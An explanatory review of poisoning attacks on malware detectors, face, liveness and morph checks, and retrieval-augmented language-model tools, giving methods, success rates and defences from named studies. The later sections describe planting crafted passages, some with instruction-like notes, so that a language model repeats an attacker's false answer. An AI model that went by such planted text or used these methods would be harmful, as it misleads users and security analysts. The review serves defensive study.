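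The targeted version needs far less poisoned data. The researchers chose one well-known app, TikTok, and added slightly varied copies of its features to the training data, all labelled malicious. Five copies made up 0.015% of the training set. With the detectors set to allow false alarms on 1% of harmless apps, five copies were enough for four detectors to flag the genuine TikTok in all ten runs, and for the neural network to flag it in eight. Overall detection of malware hardly changed. At the stricter setting of one false alarm per 1,000 harmless apps, the linear model never flagged TikTok, even with 1,000 copies, and the boosted trees needed 500 copies to flag it in every run. This attack blocks a legitimate product and doesn't let malware through, so its most likely victims are software developers and their customers.

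The researchers tested one countermeasure, a filter that looks for training samples whose labels disagree with those of their nearest neighbours. At the looser setting, with three neighbours, it failed against the targeted attack, and all five detectors flagged TikTok in every run. The planted copies lie close together and share the same false label, so the filter finds no disagreement among them. At the stricter setting, the filter protected the detector that uses a map of function calls, but it also removed so much useful data that this detector's catch rate on unpoisoned data fell from 67% to 19%.

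Other ways to hinder the attack might have fewer drawbacks. Adding a fragment to an app breaks the developer's digital signature, so a vendor could keep a list of legitimately signed apps. The vendor could also extract features from the parts of an app that it now ignores.

A newer attack can make a detector pass malicious files or flag harmless ones, and it doesn't depend on an ignored part of the file. In *Weaponizing Ground Truth*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) altered the few bytes that an antivirus engine's verdict depends on, which hardly changes the features that a detector learns from. They labeled files with 13 antivirus engines on their own computers and tried to make eight Windows malware detectors misjudge 30 malicious and 30 harmless files. With 100 poisoned variants of each target file, the attack succeeded in 92% of cases on average. The variants of one target made up 0.06%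 of the training data, but the researchers attacked all 60 targets together, so the total was 3.7%.

An outsider can make harmless software look malicious on VirusTotal itself, but nobody in these experiments got malware labelled harmless there. Yang and colleagues raised the average number of detections for 30 harmless files from zero to about 26, more than enough for a malicious label. For 30 malware files, they reduced the average from 52 to 29, still far too many for a harmless label.

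### When detectors resist

Some detectors are hard to poison. In *Lookin' Out My Backdoor!* (2023), D'Onghia, Di Cesare and colleagues at the Politecnico di Milano studied MalConv and AvastNet, two neural networks that read a program's raw bytes instead of prepared features. They trained both on 500,000 files, then simulated an update with about 64,000 newer ones, some of which they poisoned.

In the simplest attack, the researchers added the same random string of bytes to harmless files and left the correct labels in place. Even when they poisoned 30% of the data, MalConv missed at most 8.5% of the malware containing that string, compared with about 4% of malware after an ordinary update. AvastNet did worse, missing as much as 39%, but adding more poison did not reliably increase the share it missed. The researchers suspect that the networks discard the string during pooling, a step that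 keeps only the strongest signals from different parts of a file.

In *Sparsity Brings Vulnerabilities* (2023), Tian, Qiu and colleagues found the opposite for a neural network trained on EMBER's file features. Poisoning only 30 files, or 0.01% of the harmless ones, let through nearly all malware carrying the trigger. For Android apps, ten files were enough, although the trigger had to include more features.

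Their attack has two advantages over putting a random string in random files. They put the trigger in harmless files that are unlike most other harmless files, so the model can't classify them correctly from the usual features and has to rely on the trigger. They also built the trigger from values that almost no genuine file has, so the model can learn to link the trigger with harmless files without misclassifying other files.

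The two studies also gave their attackers different knowledge and control:

| What the attacker knows or controls | Detector | Poisoned share of the data | Marked malware that got through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random trigger, correct labels | MalConv | 30% | 8.5% |
| Random trigger, false labels (an insider) | MalConv | 30% | 91% |
| The detector's design | MalConv | 9% | 32% |
| The design and a fifth of the original training data | MalConv | 3% | 38% |
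| An exact copy of the detector | MalConv | 0.1% | 100% |
| The training data and the model, with direct control of feature values | Tian and colleagues' neural network | 0.005% | over 99% |

The MalConv rows are the best evidence that the attacker's knowledge matters, because the detector stays the same while the attacker's position changes. With an exact copy of the detector, D'Onghia and colleagues could compute byte strings that produce a chosen pattern inside the network, and this pattern survives the pooling step. For the most effective version of their attack, they also assumed that the vendor would collect harmless files its current product wrongly flags and label them correctly.

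D'Onghia and colleagues point out that an attacker might get an exact copy by extracting it from an installed antivirus program or through a leak. A detector that runs on customers' phones is therefore probably more exposed than one that runs only on the vendor's servers.

Tian and colleagues also tested weaker attackers. Those without the victim's training data still did well if they knew the type of model, even when limited to 16 features that they could change in real programs. When attackers also had to guess the type of model, the backdoor carried over well from a neural network to a simpler Android detector, but poorly to a tree-based Windows detector, even with thousands of poisoned files. In every case, Tian and colleagues assumed that the attacker knew which features the detector used. They acknowledge that this may be unrealistic, but argue that some features are so useful for spotting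 malware that an attacker can guess them.

Adding more poisoned files can make an attack less likely to succeed. Some vendors add a second model, a drift detector, which picks out files that differ from the training data and sends them to human analysts. Yang, Lie and Papernot simulated an attacker who knew a tenth of the training files and had to get past both models in *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection*. Beyond a certain point, adding poisoned files lowered the success rate. As the drift detector learned to tell the many poisoned files apart, it moved files with the trigger further from typical harmless ones. Malware with the trigger then looked unusual enough to be sent to an analyst.

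### Attempts on real services

The two best-known cases don't prove that poisoning harmed a real product, because proof would require evidence both that planted samples entered the product's training data and that they caused the resulting model to make mistakes.

The first began in 2020, when researchers at the antivirus company McAfee noticed an unusual rise in reports of one family of ransomware, malware that locks a victim's files and demands payment. According to AVID's *VirusTotal Poisoning* (2023), an entry in a public database of AI vulnerabilities, somebody had submitted many samples of the family to VirusTotal within a short time. They all had the same compile time, and their code was 74% to 98% similar. The uploader had used a program that rewrites code to turn one original into many mutated versions. Some of these would not run, but they still received the family's label.

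MITRE's original account, preserved in a software repository under the title *added VirusTotal case-study*, says that several vendors began to assign the mutants to the family, although most of the files would not run. It also says that the mutants poisoned the data that models use to recognise this ransomware. This is good evidence that planted files can be given labels on a live platform, and perhaps that they entered training data. But neither account names a detector that became less accurate or explains what the uploader wanted. The labels also weren't clearly false, since the mutants came from real ransomware.

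In the other case, Gmail, attackers had more control over the labels because a spammer with many accounts can falsely report spam as "not spam" in bulk. Bursztein (2018), who worked at Google, reported in *Attacks against machine learning* that some of the most advanced spam groups regularly did this. Between late November 2017 and early 2018, Google recorded at least four large-scale attempts to shift the filter this way.

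These were real attempts at poisoning, with a clear motive, against a product that ordinary people use. Bursztein does not report that any succeeded, or how much spam reached inboxes because of them. Gmail combines several classifiers with a separate system that tracks reputation, which would have limited the effect of a single skewed model. Bursztein also describes people reporting legitimate content as abusive to hurt a competitor or take revenge.

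## Can face, voice and document checks be poisoned?

Face, voice and document checks can all be poisoned. In laboratory tests, researchers have planted backdoors in every trained part of a face check and corrupted the stored records it compares faces with. In real life, people have got blended photographs, called morphs, into the identity-document system, where one document can match two faces. The harm an attack can do depends largely on whether the attacker needs an accomplice to enrol first.

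### The steps of a face check

*SoK: On the Survivability of Backdoor Attacks on Unconstrained Face Recognition Systems* (Le Roux, Teglia and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical system as a chain of programs. A detector finds the face and marks points such as the eyes. Ordinary software uses these points to rotate and crop the face into a standard position. After the liveness test, an extractor turns the picture into 512 numbers, and a matcher compares them with the enrolled template. Some products also add the new picture to the template.

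The detector, the liveness test and the extractor are usually separate neural networks, and their developers often get data or whole models from outside suppliers. Poisoning has a different effect at each step.

| Step | Possible effect of poisoning |
|---|---|
| Detecting the face | The detector marks the face wrongly, or reports a face where there is only a printed pattern |
| Testing liveness | A photo or screen that contains the trigger passes as a live person |
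| Describing the face | Different people get nearly the same description when they wear the trigger |
| Comparing with the template | An impostor matches because the stored record is false |
| Updating the template | The stored record moves gradually towards another person |

### Backdoors in the face model

In an early experiment, described in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017) added only about 50 poisoned pictures to a training set of some 600,000, or 0.008%. The model then identified more than 90% of pictures containing the trigger, the feature that activates the backdoor, as the person the researchers had chosen. The trigger could be a real object, such as a particular pair of reading glasses, and it worked for different wearers. Five pictures were enough to create a narrower backdoor that responded only to images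 resembling one chosen photo.

The attackers in this experiment did not know the model's design or the rest of its training data, but they had to label their pictures with the target's name. Chen, Liu and colleagues had in mind an insider or intruder in the team that collects and labels the data. Outsiders may also be able to poison the data through lapsed web addresses in public face datasets.

The model also had an older design, which sorts faces into a fixed list of people it has learned. A bank can't retrain its model for every new customer, so it uses an extractor that can describe faces it wasn't trained on. The extractor contains no customer names, so an attacker can't make it link a pair of glasses to a customer's name.

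Guo, Tondi and Barni (2021), in *A Master Key Backdoor for Universal Impersonation Attack against DNN-based Face Verification*, tried to make one person pass as anyone, including people who enrol after the attack. The network they attacked takes two photos and decides whether they show the same person. In 1% of the training pairs, they replaced one photo with a photo of one author and labelled the pair "same person". They then compared new photos of that author with photos of 5,749 people who were not in the training data.

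A single photo of the author matched between 56% and 79% of these people, depending on the author and the photo. With three photos, as if the system allowed three tries, the success rate was 84% to 86%, and with 3% poison it reached about 99%. Accuracy on ordinary pairs fell by only about one percentage point with 1% poison, so a routine test would probably not have exposed the backdoor.

These attackers controlled the whole training process, as a company that trains models for others would. The training set held more than 20 million pairs, so poisoning 1% of them meant poisoning over 200,000. The network was also weak even without poison. It matched the authors' faces to roughly 1% of strangers, about 100 times NIST's false-match limit for identity checks.

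The master key works much less well on modern extractors. Le Roux and colleagues tried several versions, and none succeeded more than 15.2% of the time, probably because of the difference in design. Guo and colleagues planted their backdoor in the final layers of the network, which are trained to decide whether two descriptions belong together and can learn an exception for one face. A modern matcher only measures the distance between two descriptions. To pass as everyone, the attacker's description would have to be close to thousands of others that the extractor has learned to keep far apart.

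A backdoor that relies on an accomplice is easier to plant. The accomplice enrols while wearing the trigger, and anyone else who wears it then passes as the accomplice. Le Roux and colleagues added a trigger to random faces in the training data and labelled all those faces as one person. The extractor learned to give anyone with the trigger much the same description. When they poisoned 5% of the pictures, nearly all pairs of people with the trigger matched.

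In one extractor, poisoning 0.05% of the training pictures still worked, but 0.01% failed completely. The researchers suspect that the trigger's effect fades if too much time passes between poisoned pictures. The model trained on batches of 1,024 pictures, so a poisoned picture appeared in about every second batch at 0.05% and about every tenth at 0.01%. The researchers varied the share within a single dataset, so the result doesn't show whether a larger dataset would need more poisoned pictures or the same number.

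This backdoor needs an accomplice, which limits the damage. A thief cannot use it to get into a stranger's bank account, because the stranger did not enrol wearing the trigger. It is more useful against a workplace or university, where an insider could sell access to the building.

### One backdoor in a complete system

A backdoor in one network is useful only if the trigger gets past the others. Le Roux and colleagues tested this with 20 combinations of detector, liveness test and extractor, poisoning one network at a time. They measured what share of faces the detector found, what share of those passed the liveness test, and what share of the remaining pairs matched. Multiplying the three gives the success rate for the whole system. The table shows results for one combination when both the accomplice and the attacker have the trigger.

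| Poisoned network | Trigger | Detected | Passed liveness | Matched | Whole system |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector | Faint wave pattern over the face | 97.4% | 97.6% | 98.3% | 93.4% |
| Liveness test | Faint wave pattern over the face | 94.2% | 97.7% | 89.6% | 82.5% |
| Liveness test | Glasses | 97.0% | 86.6% | 62.5% | 52.5% |
| Extractor | Faint wave pattern over the face | 94.2% | 79.4% | 95.3% | 71.3% |
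| Extractor | Small square patch | 99.0% | 20.5% | 97.8% | 19.8% |

Poisoning the detector worked best, even though the detector plays no part in identifying people. The researchers trained it to report tilted facial points whenever a face carried the trigger, so the next step rotated the face the wrong way. The liveness test and extractor had not been poisoned, but they had probably never processed faces at such angles. They accepted the tilted faces as live and gave different people similar descriptions. A vendor that checks only its extractor for poisoning would miss this attack.

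The last row shows that an independent check helps. The patch fooled the extractor almost every time, but an unpoisoned liveness test stopped about four out of five faces with the patch.

In these tests, the researchers added the triggers to digital images. Real objects gave mixed results. When the researchers printed the pattern for tilting faces on paper, the detector switched between right and wrong positions, and they did not calculate a success rate. A different printed pattern, which made the detector report a face that was not there, worked more than 95% of the time if the accomplice and the attacker both used it. The researchers also poisoned an extractor to respond to a beige sticky note and tested it with ten people over two days. It worked about 70% of the time when the two pictures being compared came from the same day, but only about 20% when they came from different days. The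 lower figure is more realistic because people rarely enrol and log in under identical conditions.

Le Roux and colleagues also found a way to stop the extractor backdoor during training. A fixed trigger is easier to learn than a human face, so the model learns to recognise the falsely labelled "person" unusually early. Their defence removes the ten people the model learns fastest from the training data, one every 500 batches. This eliminated the backdoor in all five extractor designs, but also discarded nine innocent people's pictures. The defence depends on the attacker putting the trigger under one name, and it doesn't protect the detector or the liveness test.

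### Backdoors in liveness tests

A backdoor in the liveness test could threaten ordinary customers more directly, because the attacker may not need an accomplice. The attacker holds up a photo of the victim that includes the trigger. If the liveness test passes it, even a matcher with no backdoor may accept it, because the photo does show the victim. Le Roux and colleagues added the trigger to fake faces and labelled them "live", at a poison rate of 10%. The poisoned liveness tests then passed almost every fake with the trigger. Their figures for the whole system cover two people who both have the trigger, so they don't measure how often a victim's photo would get through.

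In September 2025, Iwamatsu, Ito and Aoki tried a less visible method in *Backdoor Poisoning Attack Against Face Spoofing Attack Detection Methods*. They chose one fake, a picture of a face on a screen, as the trigger. They then used another neural network to blend that fake's features into photos of live people, with changes a viewer would hardly notice. The altered photos kept the label "live", so a reviewer wouldn't see an odd picture or an obviously wrong label.

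The tests used two liveness detectors and two public datasets: SiW, with 4,778 videos of 165 people, and OULU-NPU, with 4,950 videos of 55 people. The error rate in the table is the average of the false rejection rate for live people and the false acceptance rate for the type of fake that gets through most often.

| Dataset and detector | Poisoned share | Error before | Error after | Attack success |
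|---|---|---|---|---|
| SiW, STDN | 50% | 12.7% | 19.1% | 100% |
| SiW, PatchNet | 60% | 2.6% | 2.0% | 100% |
| OULU-NPU, PatchNet | 80% | 8.4% | 8.0% | 43% |

Iwamatsu and colleagues call this a realistic threat, but few outsiders could replace half of a vendor's data. The attack is more plausible from a supplier that provides the whole training set. They describe the detector's error as almost unchanged in the STDN case, but it rose by half, which a careful tester should notice. The PatchNet result on SiW is more worrying because the error rate showed no sign of the attack.

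Deepfake detectors also learn from labelled examples of real and fake pictures, so similar poisoning could in principle affect them. These experiments don't show how well it would work, since they used only printed photos and screens.

### Enrolling with a trigger on

An attacker can succeed without altering the training data. Chen, Shen and colleagues (2024) showed in *Rethinking the Vulnerabilities of Face Recognition Systems* that one compromised enrolment can be enough. Extractors rely heavily on a small part of the face, especially around the eyes and nose, so if two people cover that area with the same pattern, the extractor has little left to tell them apart.

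The researchers computed such a pattern using freely available face models and 50 photos from a public dataset, then printed it as a wearable patch. As with the extractor backdoor, an insider enrols wearing the patch, and anyone who later wears a copy can pass as the insider. The patch doesn't have to be designed for a particular wearer, so the insider could sell copies.

The researchers tried the attack on five commercial face-comparison services, with five volunteers as insiders and five others as attackers. When both sides wore printed patches in front of a camera, ArcSoft and Face++ each accepted 24 of 25 attempts, Alibaba 14, Tencent 8 and Huawei 2. The researchers also tested three face-recognition devices with built-in liveness checks, letting each attacker adjust the patch up to three times. One device accepted all 25 attempts and another accepted five. When the attackers also wore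 surgical-style face masks, all three devices accepted every attempt, because the masks hid most of the remaining differences between the faces.

These were real products, but the insiders and attackers were all volunteers, so no customer's account was involved. Results also depend heavily on the liveness test. When Le Roux and colleagues tested a similar pattern on the system in their table, the extractor matched 97% of the pairs that reached it, but the liveness test had already stopped about three-quarters of the faces.

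Chen, Shen and colleagues advise vendors to check for liveness and for patches at enrolment, to ask people to take off face masks, and to require a second proof of identity such as a PIN. They also trained the extractor to resist the patch. This helped at first, but the extractor's accuracy on ordinary faces then fell sharply and the protection faded.

### Morphs

A morph blends photos of two people into one picture that resembles both. If a passport carries a morph, both people can use it. This works even if the extractor has no fault, because every face check has to tolerate some difference between two photos of the same person.

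A simplified example with two-number descriptions shows why. Suppose person A has the description (1, 0) and person B has (0.28, 0.96). The matcher multiplies the corresponding numbers, adds the results and accepts any score of at least 0.7. A and B score 0.28 against each other, so neither can pass as the other. But a morph halfway between them has the description (0.8, 0.6) and scores 0.8 against each of them, so both A and B can pass a check against the morph.

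Phone apps can make morphs, and the maker can retouch them to remove traces such as odd skin texture or smudges around the eyes. Printing and rescanning a morph hides more of these traces. According to NIST's current guidance, *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) MORPH 4B* (Ngan and Grother, 2025), morphs are hardest for officials to spot when the two people have the same sex and similar age and race. Ngan and Grother also warn that a criminal can put a morph on a forged document to defeat a remote identity check, such as a bank's.

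Software can look for morphs in two ways. Single-image detectors examine only the suspect photo for traces of blending. Differential detectors compare it with a photo known to be genuine, such as one taken at a border gate. NIST gave these figures in August 2025:

| Detector | Share of morphs caught |
|---|---|
| Single-image, familiar morphing software | Up to 100%, with false alarms on 1% of genuine photos |
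| Single-image, unfamiliar morphing software | Well below 40% in some cases |
| Differential, across different morphing software | 72% to 90% for the best detectors |

Morph detection has improved considerably since 2020, when NIST reported that the single-image detectors it had tested generally missed more than 88% of morphs at a 1% false-alarm rate. But in May 2026, Biometric Update's *NIST sees biometrics developers closing in on operational morph detection* reported that new kinds of morph still cause trouble for single-image detectors. Ngan, the NIST scientist, said that one of the leading differential detectors would catch about 72% of morphs while wrongly flagging one genuine photo in 100. She suggested that agencies try such detectors behind the scenes and investigate the flagged cases afterwards.

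False alarms matter because morphs are probably rare, although nobody knows how rare. If a passport office received a million photos, 100 of them morphs, a detector with Ngan's figures would catch 72 morphs and wrongly flag about 10,000 genuine photos, or 139 for every morph caught. NIST's *FATE MORPH*, a running comparison of detectors last updated in January 2026, therefore uses a stricter standard in its summary, allowing false alarms on only 0.3% of genuine photos.

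Ngan and Grother advise each organisation to set its detector's sensitivity according to the risk and the number of cases its staff can investigate. A passport office might limit alarms to the number its reviewers can handle in a day, while a remote enrolment service could send flagged applicants to an office. Reviewers can look for traces of blending, check the file's metadata for dates or the name of an editing program, and compare the photo with earlier ones of the applicant. An unusually low match with an earlier photo may indicate a morph, but ageing, surgery or a poor picture can also cause one.

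They say the best defence is to stop applicants from supplying their own photos. A trained official can take the picture, or a secure photo booth can send it directly to the agency. A booth also needs a good liveness test, or someone could hold up a morph on a tablet. Controlling how the photo is taken matters most for first-time applicants, because the agency may have no genuine photo of them and must then rely on the less dependable single-image detectors.

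### Templates that update themselves

Faces change with age, beards and glasses, so some systems add new pictures to a user's template after a successful login. An attacker can use this to move the template towards another person's face. *Biometric Backdoors*, by Lovisotto, Eberz and Martinovic, studies an attacker who can hold the victim's device and has one photo of the victim, but can't change the template directly.

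The attacker wears coloured glasses with a pattern computed to make the extractor's description of their face resemble the victim's. When the system accepts this face, it adds the picture to the victim's template. The template then matches faces slightly closer to the attacker's own, so the next pair of glasses can disguise the attacker less. Eventually the system accepts the attacker without glasses. It also still accepts the victim, who therefore has no reason to enrol again.

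How quickly the attack works depends on how the matcher uses the stored pictures. In a simplified example, faces are points on a line, with all ten of the victim's pictures at 0 and the attacker's face at 10. The matcher accepts anything within 4 units. If it measures the distance to the nearest stored picture, the attacker can add a picture at 4 and then one at 8, which is only 2 units from their own face. If it measures the distance to the average, a picture at 4 moves the average only to 4/11, or about 0.36, so the attacker needs many more steps.

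Lovisotto and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations with three face networks and 1,000 pairs of attackers and victims. They counted an attack as successful once the system accepted more than half of the attacker's undisguised pictures. Within three attempts to add a picture, 93% to 98% of attacks succeeded under the nearest-picture rule, compared with 9% to 20% under the averaging rule. Within ten attempts, 77% to 97% succeeded under the averaging rule. Overall, more than 70% of attacks succeeded within ten attempts when the attacker knew the network.

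When the attacker had to design the glasses on a different network, only about 15% of attacks succeeded, mostly because the system rejected the disguised face from the start. The researchers added the glasses to existing photos digitally. People wearing printed glasses in front of a real phone would face changes in light and angle, so the true success rate could be lower.

The detector checks the direction of each update. Genuine pictures tend to scatter around the victim's average, whereas the attacker's pictures all lie towards the attacker's face. If c is the average and x₁ and x₂ are two successive new pictures, the detector calculates the cosine of the angle between c − x₁ and c − x₂. A value near 1 means that both pictures move the template in nearly the same direction. If the value is too high, the system removes the new pictures.

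This method caught more than 99% of attacks by the second added picture, when the system still accepted the attacker's own face less than 6% of the time. But ordinary changes can also pull in one direction. The equal error rates were 7% to 14%, meaning that at the chosen threshold the detector misses that share of malicious updates and wrongly flags the same share of genuine ones. Glasses, especially sunglasses, caused the most confusion. The user only loses an update when there is a false alarm, which seems acceptable. However, the researchers did not test the detector against an attacker who knew about it and tried to vary the direction.

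A simpler protection is to ask for more proof before changing the template. Lovisotto and colleagues cite Microsoft's Windows Hello, which required a PIN or password before an update, whereas Apple's Face ID could update after accepting a face alone. They say Apple's voice assistant, Siri, also adds new samples automatically. A voice template that updates this way might be open to the same gradual takeover, but they tested only faces, and an attacker would need a way to disguise a voice in small, controlled steps.

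### Photos altered for privacy

People can also use poisoning to protect themselves. Someone who doesn't want software to recognise them can alter a photo before posting it, so that it looks normal to friends but gives an extractor a misleading description. If a company collects the photo to train a model or build a database of faces, it gets bad data. Attackers use similar methods. Iwamatsu and colleagues made their poisoned pictures with a technique designed for hiding identities, and compared it with another, the Targeted Identity-Protection Iterative Method.

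People who alter their photos to avoid recognition must choose the alteration before they post them. They can't change the copies that others have saved, while a company can run those copies through every new model that comes out. The alteration would have to fool models that didn't exist when it was made, and the low success rate of Lovisotto and colleagues' glasses on unfamiliar networks suggests that this is difficult. A company could also train a model on altered photos so that it learns to ignore the changes, although Chen, Shen and colleagues' failed defence shows that such training can damage accuracy. Altering photos may therefore delay recognition, but it is a poor way to prevent it permanently, especially if unaltered photos of the same person are also online.

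### Real cases

Morphs are the best-documented form of poisoning in real identity systems. NIST states that people are using them to commit identity fraud. Ngan and Grother cite cases in Slovenia and one, reported by the German magazine *Der Spiegel* in 2018, in which activists got a photomontage into a passport. Ordinary border and immigration checks uncovered the known cases. Those checks were not designed to find morphs, so many more could have gone unnoticed.

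Chen, Liu and colleagues, Guo and colleagues, Le Roux and colleagues, and Iwamatsu and colleagues all planted the training backdoors they studied, and none reports finding one in a product that customers were using. That is only weak reassurance, because a backdoor can leave a product's ordinary accuracy almost unchanged, and a successful impostor looks like a normal login in the records. For a bank or passport office today, a false photo at enrolment is still the more pressing risk, because criminals already know how to make one and don't need access to the vendor's training data.

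## How does false reference material mislead a tool that looks things up?

A planted document misleads a lookup tool if the software retrieves it for the user's question and the language model then repeats its false claim. In laboratory tests, one to five planted texts per question produced the attacker's answer most of the time, including in some collections of millions of texts. There is less direct evidence about security assistants, because most studies of them measure mistakes made without an attacker.

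### The two conditions

Zou and colleagues set out two conditions that a planted text must meet. Under the retrieval condition, the text must be among the k passages the software selects for the target question. Under the generation condition, the text must lead the model to give the target answer, the wrong answer the attacker chose. They check the generation condition by showing a model the planted text alone, because a text that misleads a model by itself is more likely to do so alongside genuine passages.

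The two conditions can conflict. A copy of the question would get a very high similarity score but contain no answer, while a persuasive false claim may be worded so differently from the question that the software never selects it. PoisonedRAG therefore joins two pieces of text. An attacker who knows nothing about the retrieval software uses the question itself as the first piece. For the second, a language model can write a passage of about 30 words supporting the wrong answer.

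Suppose a town library's assistant retrieves the five passages most similar to each question, and a reader asks what colour the book-return box is. The box is green, but a prankster wants the assistant to answer "blue". If the five best genuine passages have similarity scores of 0.82, 0.79, 0.74, 0.70 and 0.66, a planted text has to score above 0.66 to reach the model.

| Planted text | Score | Retrieved? | Likely answer |
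|---|---|---|---|
| "What colour is the book-return box?" | 0.98 | Yes | Green, because the text contains no answer |
| "Since the spring repainting, readers have dropped their loans into a blue container." | 0.61 | No | Green |
| The question followed by the claim | 0.88 | Yes | Possibly blue |

The combined text replaces the weakest genuine passage and leaves the other four. Five differently worded versions, all scoring above 0.82, would replace all five, and the model would read nothing genuine. The size of the library's collection hardly matters, because the planted texts only have to outscore the passages closest to the question.

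On Natural Questions, a standard set of test questions, Zou and colleagues' system nearly always retrieved texts that merely repeated the question, but it gave the wrong answer only 3% of the time. Texts containing only the false claim succeeded 69% of the time, because the system retrieved only about half of them. Texts that combined the question and the false claim succeeded 97% of the time. On another question set, HotpotQA, the false claim alone always succeeded, so an attacker doesn't necessarily need to include the question.

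### Five texts among millions

In their main test, Zou and colleagues used three collections of about 2.7 million, 5.2 million and 8.8 million texts. They chose 100 questions for each collection and planted five texts per question. Across eight language models, including GPT-4 and Google's PaLM 2, the systems gave the attacker's answer to between 88% and 99% of the questions. An attacker who knew the retrieval software had no consistent advantage. The attack also succeeded 94% to 100% of the time on a chatbot with 21 million Wikipedia passages.

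In another test, the system had to decide whether the retrieved texts supported or refuted a claim, which is close to what a scam checker does. It gave the verdict the attacker wanted on 97 of 100 claims.

These attacks are hard to notice because they have little effect on answers to other questions. When the researchers asked 1,000 unrelated questions, the system retrieved a planted text for 0.3% of them, and none of its answers changed.

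The success rates may be slightly too high, because a program counted any response containing the target answer as a success. In one response, GPT-4 credited the wrong composer "in an alternate universe" and then named the right one. When people checked GPT-4's answers to the Natural Questions set, the success rate fell from 97% to 92%.

### Do planted texts have to outnumber correct ones?

If an attacker plants five texts and the tool retrieves five, every text the model receives may be poisoned. In *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue that PoisonedRAG works only when planted texts outnumber the retrieved texts that contain the correct answer. They consider this unrealistic because planting many texts is costly and makes discovery more likely.

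Zou and colleagues' own figures support only a weaker version of this objection. They varied how many of the five retrieved texts were planted and measured the success rate on three question sets:

| Planted texts among the five | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS-MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48% | 54% | 44% |
| 2 | 76% | 64% | 65% |
| 3 | 84% | 78% | 84% |
| 4 | 90% | 88% | 93% |
| 5 | 100% | 100% | 99% |

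Each additional planted text helps the attacker, but a single one among four genuine texts still succeeds about half the time. When Zhang, Chen and colleagues reran the PoisonedRAG attack with one planted text per question, it succeeded 52% to 83% of the time, depending on the model and question set. They also examined 50 ordinary questions and found that, for most, fewer than three of the five retrieved passages contained the correct answer. A planted text is therefore often retrieved alongside at most two passages with the correct answer, and the rest cover the subject without answering the question.

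### Attacks with one or two documents

Zhang, Chen and colleagues designed an attack called CorruptRAG that uses one text per question. The text mentions the correct answer, describes it as outdated and presents the false answer as the latest finding. This exploits language models' tendency to favour recent information, which is normally useful in a tool meant to keep up with events. The attack succeeded 84% to 98% of the time on four OpenAI models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4o, and the rates stayed similar when the system retrieved 30 passages instead of five.

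ToxicRAG turns the same idea into a fuller story. Its single document acknowledges the accepted answer, describes invented events that overturned it, and names several authorities that supposedly endorse the new one. Lu and colleagues tested the attack on four small models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. It succeeded on 86% to 91% of questions from Natural Questions, 74% to 80% from HotpotQA, and 61% to 63% from MS-MARCO.

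*InceptionRAG* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that plants two passages per question, neither of which states the false answer. In the library example, one passage might say that the museum's return box is blue, and the other that the museum and library boxes are the same colour. A model that reads both can infer that the library's box is blue. In tests on a system that retrieved ten passages per question and used Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, the attack succeeded on 88% of the questions tested from Natural Questions and 90% of those from HotpotQA.

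A reviewer who reads documents one at a time could easily miss this attack, because the false conclusion appears only when someone combines them. But the passages also carry short notes meant to make them look authoritative, some of which read like instructions to the model, so the result doesn't show what false facts could do on their own. The attackers could also test the attack on the target system, with up to 25 queries for each question.

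| Attack | Planted texts per question | Texts retrieved | Models | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG | 5 | 5 | Eight, including GPT-4 and PaLM 2 | 88–99% |
| CorruptRAG | 1 | 5 | GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4o | 84–98% |
| ToxicRAG | 1 | 5 | Four models with 4–8 billion parameters | 61–91% |
| InceptionRAG | 2 | 10 | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 88–90% on two question sets |

These rates aren't comparable across attacks, because the teams used different models, collections and ways of counting. CorruptRAG's success rate, for example, fell to between 28% and 77% when Lu and colleagues ran it on their small models. But together the results show that an attacker doesn't need a majority of the retrieved texts.

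### Why threat intelligence is exposed

Threat intelligence is information about attackers, their methods and the traces they leave. These traces, called indicators of compromise, include the fingerprints of malicious files and the network addresses attackers use. Security teams use language models to summarise threat reports, match indicators to known malware and advise on which vulnerabilities to fix.

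A false report could distort any of this work. If it lists a harmless company's address as malicious, an assistant may recommend blocking that company. If it describes a useless fix for a real vulnerability, the customer may stay exposed while believing the problem is solved. *AuthRank* (Jia, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) adds that analysts may waste time on invented threats while a real attack continues.

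Many correct documents usually protect against a single false one, but a new threat has few. On the first day of an attack, there may be only one genuine report, so two planted reports can outnumber it. The model can't rely on what it learned in training either, because the threat didn't exist then.

In a small test, Jia and colleagues asked an AI assistant five questions about four hacking groups. They planted false documents and gave each document a credibility score based on its links to other documents. The assistant answered four questions correctly. For the fifth, about the purpose of a group called Scattered Spider, the software retrieved only planted documents. All the scores were low, and the assistant gave no answer. Giving no answer is safer than giving a wrong one, but the result shows that ranking sources can't help if no good source reaches the model.

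Waiting for official confirmation would reduce the risk but delay the tool's warnings. *Preventing Poisoning Attacks on AI based Threat Intelligence Systems* (2018) observed that news of vulnerabilities appears first outside the traditional channels, and warned that outsiders could use those informal sources to contradict valid reports. Attackers can also study and contribute to many threat feeds. The volume of reports makes it hard for people to check each one. More than 48,000 vulnerabilities were reported in 2025 alone, according to Meng, Tang and colleagues in *Uncovering Vulnerabilities of LLM-Assisted Cyber Threat Intelligence* (2025).

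### Can people or models spot a fabricated report?

Threat reports are easy to imitate because they follow set forms and use a specialised vocabulary. *NLP-Based Techniques for Cyber Threat Intelligence* (2023), a survey, describes how researchers used GPT-2, an early language model, to write fake threat reports, then used them to poison a system that extracts facts from such texts.

Jia and colleagues cite a study by Huang and colleagues in which people, whatever their background, could not tell machine-generated threat intelligence from genuine reports. This suggests that an awkward style will rarely reveal a fake. But the study didn't quite test whether people can spot false claims, because a machine-written report can be accurate. An analyst who checked the claims against other evidence might do better than one who judged the text alone.

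Language models can also accept an invented vulnerability as real. *Using LLMs for Security Advisory Investigations* (2025) tested ChatGPT with security advisories, which are notices that describe vulnerabilities. Each known vulnerability has a CVE number in a public catalogue. ChatGPT gave the right number for 94 of 100 genuine advisories. When given 100 advisories for vulnerabilities that didn't exist, it still supplied numbers, of which 10% belonged to real but unrelated vulnerabilities and the rest were made up.

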